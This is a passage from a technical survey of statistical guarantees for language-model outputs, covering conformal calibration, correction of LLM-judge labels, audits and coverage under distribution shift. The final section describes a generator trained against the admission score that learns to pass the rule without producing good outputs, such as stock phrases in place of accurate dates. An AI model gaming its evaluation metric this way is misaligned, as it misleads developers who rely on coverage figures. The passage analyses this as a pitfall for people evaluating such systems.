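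Counting only pictures labelled "good" would exclude unrelated ones. But the more a prompt changes, the less likely the picture is to be a copy and the more likely it is to be unrelated, so the share of good pictures could rise and then fall as the threshold increases. That would break the condition that a higher threshold never lowers expected admissibility. Learn Then Test doesn't require this condition, but it needs more data. With 26 images and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding test could certify at most about 79% of pictures as good, even if every evaluator called every picture good.

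Human labels also can't improve the model. When Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated on radiologists' verdicts, the sets needed most of the ten available reports.

### When a stricter cut-off is conservative

Raising the cut-off is certain to be safe only when every output above it is good, because the corollary by Quach and colleagues then applies. If some bad outputs still pass, a higher cut-off may barely reduce η, the rate of sets that contain an admissible output but no good one.

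In the earlier example, the model can never answer 20% of prompts, and the rule admits every good output and 5% of bad ones. Reaching a 90% target took 15 draws, with η at 11%. If a higher cut-off admits half of the good outputs and 2.5% of the bad ones, calibration takes 29 draws and η is still 10%. The model produces a good output for at most 80% of prompts, so if 90% of sets pass, at least 10% of all sets must pass without containing a good output. The stricter rule helps only if it makes calibration fail, as it would with a limit of 20 draws.

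A developer can check whether a higher cut-off removes the right outputs by having people label samples at several levels of the admission score. If the labelers find 20 bad outputs among 100 just above the current cut-off, 8 among 100 at a higher level and 1 among 100 near the top, raising the cut-off should help. If they find about 20 at every level, the score isn't measuring the target quality in that range, and a higher cut-off would discard outputs without reducing the share of bad ones.

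Adding a second requirement may work better. In the council example, no overlap cut-off could exclude the July summary while keeping the June one, but a rule that also rejects any summary whose date differs from the reference's could do so. Every output that passes the combined rule also passes the overlap rule, so the original guarantee still holds.

### Correcting automatic labels with a few human ones

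Suppose an LLM judge labels thousands of answers and people check a few hundred of them, chosen at random. Prediction-powered inference uses the checked answers to estimate how far the error rate calculated from the judge's labels is from the true rate, then corrects the calculated rate by that difference. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) uses this method to calibrate thresholds.

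Let L be the loss according to people and L̃ the loss according to the judge, with n answers labelled by both and N labelled only by the judge. The estimated error rate is

average of L̃ over the N answers + average of (L − L̃) over the n answers.

Suppose the judge marks 9% of 5,000 released answers as wrong. People check another 200 and find 36 wrong, 18 of which the judge missed. Those 18 are 9% of the 200, so the estimated error rate rises by 9 percentage points to 18%.

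The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is. Both groups of answers come from the same distribution, so the judge's average loss is the same in each and cancels out, leaving the average human loss. The cancellation would fail if people checked only the answers that looked suspicious.

A better judge makes the estimate more precise. If the judge usually agrees with people, L − L̃ is nearly always zero and a few human labels are enough to estimate its average. The table compares the lenient judge above with a better one that flags 32 of the 36 wrong answers and 16% of the other 5,000. The last column gives an upper limit on the true error rate at 90% confidence.

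| Labels | Estimate | Standard error | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels alone | 18% | 2.7 points | 22.0% |
| With the lenient judge | 18% | 2.1 points | 22.3% |
| With the better judge | 18% | 1.1 points | 21.3% |

By standard error, 200 human labels combined with the better judge are as precise as nearly 1,200 human labels alone. The upper limits, which determine the certified threshold, improve far less. They come from a method that Einbinder and colleagues designed for yes-or-no losses, which adds an exact binomial limit on the rate of errors the judge flags to another on the rate of errors it misses. With δ = 0.1, the first limit uses 0.01 of the permitted failure probability and the second uses 0.09. The sum is cautious because both rates are unlikely to be at their limits together.

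To calibrate, the system runs the fixed-order test from the first section, starting with the most cautious threshold. A threshold passes if its upper limit is below α. This gives the two-level guarantee for the loss as people define it.

In the image-classification experiment, the automatic label was a classifier's best guess, which was right about 81% of the time. Using these labels without correction pushed coverage below the 85% target. With few human labels, the method for yes-or-no losses did better than using human labels alone, and more accurate automatic labels led to smaller prediction sets and less variable coverage. A version based on a normal approximation gave even smaller sets, but with 130 human labels it missed the coverage target in 18% of trials, more than the permitted 10%.

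In another experiment, a language model classified film reviews and stopped reading once it was confident. The automatic labels were about 93% accurate. With 300 human labels, the yes-or-no method usually allowed earlier stopping than human labels alone. With 4,000 labels, that advantage disappeared, and a more general version of the method did better.

If the judge's labels are unrelated to the human ones, correcting for them adds noise and gives a less precise result than ignoring the judge. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) suggests first adjusting the judge's scores to match the human labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) finds that combining all available judges usually gives more accurate probabilities than keeping only the best few, if there are labels to calibrate the combination. A judge that is right 30% of the time on yes-or-no questions is as informative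 as one that is right 70% of the time, since its votes can be reversed.

For sets of outputs, the judge's errors need to be corrected over the whole set. Correcting its average error per output would miss that one false admission can make a whole set pass. The loss is 1 when the set contains no good output, so to determine it a person has to read outputs until they find a good one, or read all of them if there is none.

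**Estimating the judge's two error rates.** *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the share of wrong answers that the judge flags, t, and the share of correct answers that it flags, f. If the true error rate is α, the judge's reported error rate will be f + (t − f)α. The lenient judge has t = 0.5 and f = 0, so its reported rate must be below 10% to certify a true error rate below 20%. Because t is estimated from a small number of wrong answers, the limit has to be lowered to about 7%, and the reported 9% is too high to certify.

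In Feng and colleagues' experiments, prediction-powered methods were more likely than their own method to certify a system that deserved it. They accept this disadvantage because developers can use t and f to choose a judge and to see when human labels alone would work better. Their formula needs care with small samples, because it uses a normal approximation and treats an observed f of zero as certain.

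### Letting the judge decide only some cases

A developer can also accept the judge's verdicts only where they are likely to be right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) does this for a judge that picks the better of two responses. Its method accepts a verdict only if the judge's confidence reaches a calibrated threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α of the accepted verdicts will agree with the majority of human annotators.

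To measure confidence, the method gives the judge a few examples of one annotator's preferences and records the probability the judge assigns to each response. It repeats this for several annotators and averages these probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

The same fixed-order test sets the threshold, starting at the highest confidence. If α and δ are both 0.1, a threshold with 100 calibration comparisons above it meets the exact binomial limit only if the judge disagrees with people on at most five of them.

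Jung and colleagues tested a sequence of judges that passes a comparison to a stronger model only if the weaker one isn't confident enough. They calibrated it on 500 human-labelled comparisons of summaries, with a 90% target. The system decided 56% of new comparisons and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4-turbo never met the target when it had to decide every comparison. When the researchers chose its threshold from the observed disagreement without a statistical margin, it met the target in only 48% of splits. Current judges may decide more cases, but they would need the same margin.

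Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) show in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* that agreement with people doesn't always rise with these confidence scores. They consider this a weakness in the guarantee and train a separate score to rank the judge's verdicts. But the guarantee doesn't need agreement to rise steadily, because the fixed-order test also works for losses that go up and down. A dip in agreement can still stop the search early, though, which sends more cases to people.

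Recent work extends the approach to other kinds of verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a judge that is unsure about a factual answer searches the web for evidence and tries again before passing the case to a person. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidates by first making a shortlist that probably contains the one people prefer.

When such a judge is part of an admission function, people must label the cases it leaves undecided, because dropping them would make the calibration set easier than the cases seen in real use. Suppose the judge labels 600 of 1,000 calibration outputs with at most 10% disagreement, and people label the other 400. About 60 labels could still be wrong, and all of them could be false admissions. They may also involve the same kind of misleading output, since the judge labeled each one with high confidence.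 A developer who mainly fears false admissions can calibrate the judge's "admissible" verdicts separately, so that the 10% limit applies to those alone.

### Auditing a finished system

A small audit after calibration can put an upper bound on η. People review the sets produced at the deployed threshold for a random sample of new prompts, and count those that contain something admissible but nothing good. If the true rate were p, the chance of finding no such sets in m independent cases would be (1−p)^m. For p = 10% and m = 29 this is 4.7%, so 29 cases without a failure rule out a rate above 10% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 cases without a failure.

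The same exact binomial limit gives the sample sizes needed when the audit finds a failure or two.

| Failures found | Cases to exclude a rate above 10% | Above 5% | Above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The developer has to fix the sample size before seeing any results. Extending the sample from 29 cases to 46 after a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass, and so does repeating the whole audit. A system with a 10% failure rate has about a 13% chance of passing at least one of three audits of 29 cases.

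Suppose calibration gives a miss rate under A of at most 10%, with δ = 0.05, and an audit of 59 sets finds no failures. Then η is at most 5%, and at least 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 85%, of sets contain a good output. Calibration and the audit each have at most a 5% chance of giving a false bound, so the 85% bound holds with at least 90% confidence. This calculation needs the two-level guarantee because the audit applies to one particular threshold.

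The developer could also ignore A and count every set without a good output. If 6 of 59 sets failed, the 95% limit on the true miss rate would be about 19%, so the audit would establish only about 81% coverage. Auditing η gives a stronger result here because it uses what calibration has already established, but it requires running the admission function on the audited sets, which may need reference answers. If nobody can supply those for new prompts, the direct count is the only option.

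A developer who wants 90% coverage under G could set α = 0.05 and aim for η of at most 0.05. The audit has to come after lowering α, since a lower α can lead to more draws and a higher η.

### What local labels buy in medical question answering

A hospital might have a few hundred or a few thousand labelled questions of its own. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studies how to use them when a vision-language model answers questions about medical images. The system releases an answer if its confidence is high enough, and Learn Then Test limits the error rate among released answers, with δ = 0.05.

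The experiments covered nine confidence scores on five open-weight models. All the labels could be used to set the threshold for an existing score, or half could be used to retrain the score, a small predictor that uses the model's internal activations, and the other half to set its threshold. The table shows the share of answers released at a 20% error limit, with one guarantee covering all five models.

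| Benchmark | Labelled questions | All labels for the threshold (best score) | Half for retraining (best score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 1,000 | 11.3% | 37.6% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 2,500 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| PATH-VQA | 2,500 | 0% | 11.4% |

With 250 labels or fewer, no threshold passed for the five models together. With 500 SLAKE labels, retraining released 9.8% of answers on average, but only two of five random samples of labels produced a valid threshold. The average counts the other three samples as zero, so it can make the method look more dependable than it is.

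For a single strong model, retraining the score can waste scarce labels. With 500 SLAKE questions, Qwen3-VL-8B could release 48.7% of its answers when all the labels were used to set the threshold, compared with 5.1% after retraining the same kind of score. Only some single models passed at a stricter 10% error limit, and nothing passed at 5%.

The results also depend on which units the researchers treat as independent. All five models answered each question, so their answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Treating the answers as independent would have raised the share released on SLAKE from 6.0% to 26.9% for one score, but the error rate on test questions would have exceeded the limit. SLAKE also has about 12 questions per image. When images were treated as the independent unit, none of the original scores passed, while the best retrained score still released 30.6%.

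The labels came from GPT-5 mini, which saw the image, the question, the reference answer and the model's response. It agreed with a text-matching program on 97.9% of closed questions, and with one non-expert annotator on 96.5% of a sample of free-form answers. When it disagreed with the annotator, it usually rejected an answer that the annotator accepted, so its errors probably do more to reduce the number of answers released than to hide mistakes. But no clinician checked the labels, and an annotator without medical training may miss the same errors as GPT-5 mini. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore state their guarantee relative to these labels and don't present the 20% limit as clinically acceptable.

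### What a published guarantee should state

A reader needs enough detail to identify the event that the percentage describes. For news summaries, a useful statement might read as follows.

> For articles like those used in calibration, at least 90% of sets contain a summary with a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 and no date that differs from the reference. This holds with 95% probability over the choice of 600 calibration articles. People checked 59 sets, and every set that passed this rule contained a correct summary. Calibration succeeded on the first attempt. Sets contain four summaries on average. The system declines 6% of articles, and these count toward the 90%.

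The report has to state the admission function and its cut-off together. If the function is an LLM judge, its version and prompt are part of the definition. If people supplied the verdicts, the report should state who they were, what they were asked and how often they agreed with one another.

*Agreement with people* should be reported with separate rates for false admissions and false rejections. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, reports that an LLM judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. False admissions made up 0.9% of all answers, and false rejections made up 10.8%. The judge admitted only about 3% of the answers that people considered wrong, which the overall agreement rate doesn't show.

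A team that keeps drawing new calibration samples until one passes has a higher chance of error than δ, as does a team that lowers the cut-off after each failure. A report should therefore give the number of calibration attempts and say what changed between them. For repeated experiments, it should give the share of runs that failed and should not average coverage over the successful runs alone.

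*Set size* shows how much work the user still has to do. Researchers should report it for each target, along with the maximum number of draws. On TriviaQA, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues found no finite threshold for targets of 85% and above, so their system used all 20 draws for every question, which an average over all targets would hide. The equivalent figure is the share of text kept for filters, and the share of prompts answered for systems that can abstain.

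## Does the guarantee hold for every kind of prompt, and after conditions change?

Suppose 80% of a system's prompts concern common topics and 20% concern rare ones. If its answer sets contain an admissible answer for 98% of common prompts and 58% of rare ones, overall coverage is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58%, or 90%. The system meets a 90% marginal guarantee, but someone who asks only about rare topics gets no admissible answer 42% of the time.

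More calibration data would not close the gap in coverage between common and rare topics, because the threshold already gives 90% coverage on average. The gap also makes overall coverage depend on the mix of prompts. If rare topics grow to half of all prompts, coverage falls to 78%, even though the system handles each kind of prompt as before.

A developer who knows the groups can calibrate a separate threshold for each one, but each threshold is then based on less data. With 500 calibration prompts, only about 100 are rare, so the long-run coverage for rare prompts has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a single threshold set on all 500. Without assumptions about the data, however, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual prompt only by giving vacuous outputs, such as the set of all answers.

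### Equal coverage can hide unequal quality

Groups with the same coverage under the admission function may still get answers of different quality. Suppose the function admits every good output and 5% of bad ones. For common topics, each draw has a 0.3 probability of being good. For rare topics, the same probability applies to 60% of prompts, and the model never produces a good output for the other 40%. The developer calibrates the number of draws separately for each group, with a target of 90% coverage.

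| Topics | Draws | Sets with an admissible output | Sets with a good output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 6 | 91% | 88% |
| Rare | 28 | 90% | 60% |

The rule is equally lenient towards both groups, but the rare prompts need more draws and so produce more false admissions.

The rule's error rate may also differ between groups, in either direction. An LLM judge that knows little about an obscure person may accept invented details. A judge that checks claims against a short encyclopaedia article may reject true details that the article leaves out, so the filter deletes more text than necessary. An audit of η, the rate of sets with something admissible but nothing good, therefore has to cover each group. Among 59 randomly chosen prompts, only about 12 would be rare, and even if none of those 12 failed, the audit would rule out only failure rates above 22% for rare prompts.

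### Guarantees for chosen groups

Conformal factuality deletes doubtful claims from an answer. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) extends this method by letting the threshold depend on features of the prompt and the answer.

1. For each calibration answer, find r_i, the lowest threshold that removes every inadmissible claim.
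2. Choose features, such as the topic, the length of the answer or the number of views of a Wikipedia page.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts a threshold from the features. The fit charges 1−α per unit when the predicted threshold is below r_i and α per unit when it is above. With α = 0.1, a shortfall costs nine times as much as an excess, which pushes the formula up to a level that about 90% of the r_i don't exceed.
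4. Include the new answer in the fit. Its r is unknown, so the procedure tries possible values, refits the formula for each, and uses the largest value that is no higher than its own fitted threshold.

With a constant as the only feature, this is ordinary conformal factuality. In general, the guarantee is

E[ f(X) × (success − (1−α)) ] = 0

for every function f that is a weighted sum of the features X. "Success" is 1 if the filtered answer contains no inadmissible claim and 0 otherwise. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation says that the success rate in that group is exactly 1−α. The groups may overlap. The exact equality requires a small random adjustment to the threshold, so two runs may filter the same answer differently.

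A nonnegative function f can also describe a change in the mix of prompts. In the opening example, a method that guarantees 90% for both common and rare topics still gives 90% when rare topics grow to half of all prompts. The guarantee covers only changes that the chosen features can express, and using many features slows the computation and can reduce how much text the method keeps.

Cherian and colleagues tested the conditional method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people from Wikipedia, grouped by how often readers had viewed each person's page in one month. Coverage varied with popularity under a single threshold but stayed close to the target in every group under the conditional method, because the filter kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones. There is less evidence for the least-viewed group, which made up only 1.5% of the data, or about 88 of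 the 5,890 calibration biographies. The test also used a looser standard than usual, counting an answer with up to three false claims as a success.

### A promise that varies with the prompt

When Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering at the 90% level removed nearly the whole answer, while filtering at the 63% level kept nearly all of it.

The level-adaptive method chooses the error rate for each prompt. It uses separate data to learn the strictest level likely to preserve a chosen share of the claims, such as 70%. It then calibrates the thresholds with these varying levels and gives each answer the resulting probability that it contains no false claim. The method guarantees that these probabilities are accurate on average within chosen groups. For example, among answers about heart disease with a probability between 70% and 80%, between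 70% and 80% contain no false claim.

This works only if the features include the promised probability. In a simulation that used a constant as the only feature, the promised probability was unrelated to the actual success rate. Users also need to see the promised probability, because an answer at 63% may look the same as one at 90%. The method keeps more text by accepting more risk, and it can't make a doubtful claim more reliable.

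Cherian and colleagues also built a better selection score, a weighted combination of the frequency score, the confidence score, the positional score and the probability the model gives to the claim being true. They chose the weights by repeatedly running the conditional calibration on training data and adjusting them to keep more claims. They then used separate data to set the final thresholds. On medical questions with a 90% target, the combined score kept an average of 39% of claims, compared with 24% for frequency scoring alone.

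With the adaptive level added, most medical answers kept at least 70% of their claims, at guaranteed probabilities between 50% and 85%. The scores were less informative for biographies. When no false claims were allowed, the guaranteed probability was unlikely to exceed 50%.

The labels in these experiments came from language models. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the medical answers and judged whether a reference answer supported each claim. Only 201 of the several thousand questions had reference answers written by physicians. The results therefore show that the guaranteed probabilities hold for the model's labels, which may be more lenient on some medical topics than on others.

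### Adapting without named groups

Rubashevskii and colleagues adapt the threshold to each prompt without choosing groups in advance. They convert the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and train a small neural network to predict from it how strict the threshold should be. They divide the claim scores by this prediction, then use separate data to calibrate one threshold for the divided scores. The marginal guarantee holds however poorly the network predicts, but the method does not guarantee coverage within a category.

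Tests of the method covered eight categories of long answers, with 300 answers per category. The table shows two categories for each of two models, at an 80% target.

| Model and category | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, adaptive | Claims removed, one threshold | Claims removed, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 82.0% | 85.5% |
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 83.2% |
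| Gemma 3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 81.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B, movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 85.1% | 80.6% |

Across all eight categories, the average distance from the target fell from 3.6 to 0.9 percentage points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma. A separate threshold for each category gave slightly smaller distances, 0.3 and 0.5 points, but requires knowing each prompt's category. Cherian and colleagues' method, given the category labels, mostly overshot the target by one to three points and removed more claims from Gemma's answers.

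The adaptive method moves the losses between categories without reducing them much overall. The filter deleted more than 80% of the correct claims with either a single or an adaptive threshold, because the selection score was too weak to separate them from the false ones.

GPT-4o supplied the labels, and its F1 score on the 40 claims that people checked was 0.898. That sample contained about five claims per category, far too few to tell whether GPT-4o was more accurate on landmarks than on artworks. Its labels could therefore be less accurate for some categories, even though the table shows similar coverage across them.

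*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) applies a similar regression to sets of sampled answers, with a looser threshold for harder prompts. On GSM8K, a single threshold with a 90% target covered 90% of problems overall but 56% in the worst group, and returned an average of 4.4 of the five sampled answers. The threshold that varied by prompt also covered 90% overall, but covered 86% in the worst group and returned an average of 1.5 answers.

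In the same experiment, a simpler baseline that always returned one top-ranked answer covered 96% of problems overall and 87% in the worst group. The conditional method therefore corrected a badly performing threshold but did not beat the baseline. On simulated data with an 80% target, the conditional method's average coverage stayed within one percentage point of the target with 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 calibration prompts. Larger calibration sets mainly made the size of the answer sets more stable.

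### New users, new documents and new models

Several kinds of change after calibration can break exchangeability between the calibration cases and new ones. New users may ask about different topics, which changes the mix of prompts. New documents can change which answers are right. If a council extends a bridge closure from June to July, the answer "until June" becomes wrong, and its calibration label is out of date. A new model version may generate different claims or give them different selection scores.

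Chen and colleagues tested what happens when the calibration answers come from another model. They filtered answers from Qwen3-4B using thresholds set on 50 examples that GPT-4 had written and people had labelled, and compared the results with thresholds set on 50 of Qwen3-4B's own answers. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the drop was large on mathematics. Filtering with some entailment scores still met the target, but only by deleting many more true claims, and the results for these scores differed when the test answers came from other models.

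The two calibration sets also differed in who labelled them. People labelled the GPT-4 examples, while GPT-5-nano labelled the rest of the data. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the change of admission function rather than the change of model.

A second test imitated the errors a model can make when given misleading material. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones written by GPT-5-nano, leaving the retrieved documents unchanged. They kept a false claim only if the model judged that it could have made the claim itself. Factuality fell sharply as the share of false claims rose. The test is severe because this selection favours falsehoods that a language model finds plausible.

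Adding similar false claims to the calibration answers raised the thresholds. When 25% of the test claims were false replacements, calibrating with 10% false replacements still left factuality well below the target. Calibrating with 25% restored factuality to the target, but many more answers lost all their claims. Recalibration did not make the scores better at separating plausible false claims from true ones.

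### Reweighting old labels

If the mix of prompts is all that has changed, a developer can give more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new prompts. In the opening example, rare topics rise from 20% to 50% of prompts. Each calibration case on a rare topic gets a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each one on a common topic gets 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Setting the threshold from the weighted scores restores 90% coverage for the new mix, though not for each group. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the uneven weights make the result about as precise as one from 640 equally weighted prompts.

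In practice, the weights are unknown and keep changing. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates them by comparing the features of incoming prompts and answers with those of the calibration data, which requires no new labels. It runs several estimators at once and restarts them at different intervals (1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on). It combines them according to their recent performance, so it can follow both sudden changes and slow trends.

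The theory has four assumptions.

- The same prompt and answer must keep the same chance of each label, and no kind of case may become more common by an unlimited factor. This excludes changed facts and entirely new kinds of prompt.
- The true weights must follow a particular formula, the exponential of a weighted sum of the chosen features.
- The function used to fit the weights must meet a technical condition, which common choices do.
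- After an initial period, the estimated weights must not shrink towards zero across the calibration data.

A new model version can satisfy the first assumption, because the answer is part of what the method reweights. But the old model must have written enough answers like the new ones, and the selection score must work the same way as before.

Under these assumptions, the average error rate over T steps differs from α by an amount that grows no faster than

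max( (V/T)^(2/3), T^(−1/2) ) + n^(−1/2),

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. V adds up how much the distribution changes from each step to the next. The first term disappears over time only if V grows more slowly than T, so the method can't keep up with large changes at every step. The bound also concerns an average over time, and a run of bad answers early on can cancel against a cautious period later.

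Hu and colleagues first simulated four patterns of change on the medical questions and biographies described above, with a 90% target. The ranges cover all four patterns.

| Method | Medical: success rate | Medical: claims kept | Biographies: success rate | Biographies: claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold | 81–83% | 91% | 88% | 78% |
| Cherian and colleagues | 94–95% | 36–40% | 72–73% | 91% |
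| CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% | 90% | 75% |

CoFact came closest to the target on both datasets. The older method's 72–73% is hard to reconcile with its theory, which says the guarantee should hold under many changes in page views, the feature the simulation changed. That result may reflect how Hu and colleagues set up the comparison.

They also built WildChat+ from 1,450 real prompts that people sent to a chatbot, with topics that drift over time. They calibrated on the earlier half and tested on the later half. A fixed threshold and the method of Cherian and colleagues both stayed below the 90% target for most of the test. CoFact also fell short for the first 50 steps, while it had little new data to learn from, but was close to the target after step 150. Users who arrive just after a change therefore get less protection than later ones.

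WildChat+ contains only prompts that GPT-4o-mini judged answerable from Wikipedia, and an automatic procedure labelled the claims by checking them against Wikipedia passages. The results can depend on those labels. For example, when asked about Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software, the model called it "open-source", and CoFact removed the word as a hallucination. Microsoft publishes most of the source code under an open licence but distributes its finished version under a proprietary one, so a different judge might have kept the word.

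When correct labels arrive after each answer, a system can adjust its threshold directly. Hu and colleagues tested one such method and found that its results depended heavily on the size of each adjustment. On the medical questions, the size its inventors recommended gave a success rate of 97–98% but kept only about a fifth to a quarter of the claims.

### Training against the admission score

Developers can also change the conditions by training the generator to produce outputs with higher admission scores after the system has been calibrated. The old guarantee then no longer applies, because the new outputs come from a different process than the calibration outputs. Coverage under A may rise, which is the aim of the training, but it can also fall. For example, if training makes the model more confident in everything it writes, a stopping rule based on likelihood will stop sampling too soon.

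Recalibrating on outputs from the trained model restores the guarantee for A, but if the training has weakened the link between A and the target quality G, recalibrating can't repair it. The training rewards outputs that pass the rule, whether or not they are good. A model trained on word overlap could learn to fill every news summary with stock phrases from the reference summaries while becoming less accurate about dates.

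In the following example, the rule admits every good output, and the developer recalibrates the number of draws for a 90% target after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Draws that are good | 30% | 35% |
| Bad draws that the rule admits | 5% | 40% |
| Draws per prompt | 6 | 3 |
| Sets with an admissible output | 91% | 94% |
| Sets with a good output | 88% | 73% |

The model has improved slightly, the guarantee still holds, and users have half as many answers to read. But η has risen from about 3% to 22%, so more users get a set with no good answer. A developer who looks only at coverage and set size would conclude that the training had worked.

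Training before calibration preserves the guarantee for A but can raise false admissions in the same way. Repeatedly rewriting a prompt or choosing among model versions to get higher admission scores can also raise them. An audit of the old model does not apply to the new one, so people have to label a fresh sample of outputs after each round of training. A team can also keep a second admission function out of training and use it only for calibration, though this helps less if both functions accept the same kinds of bad output.
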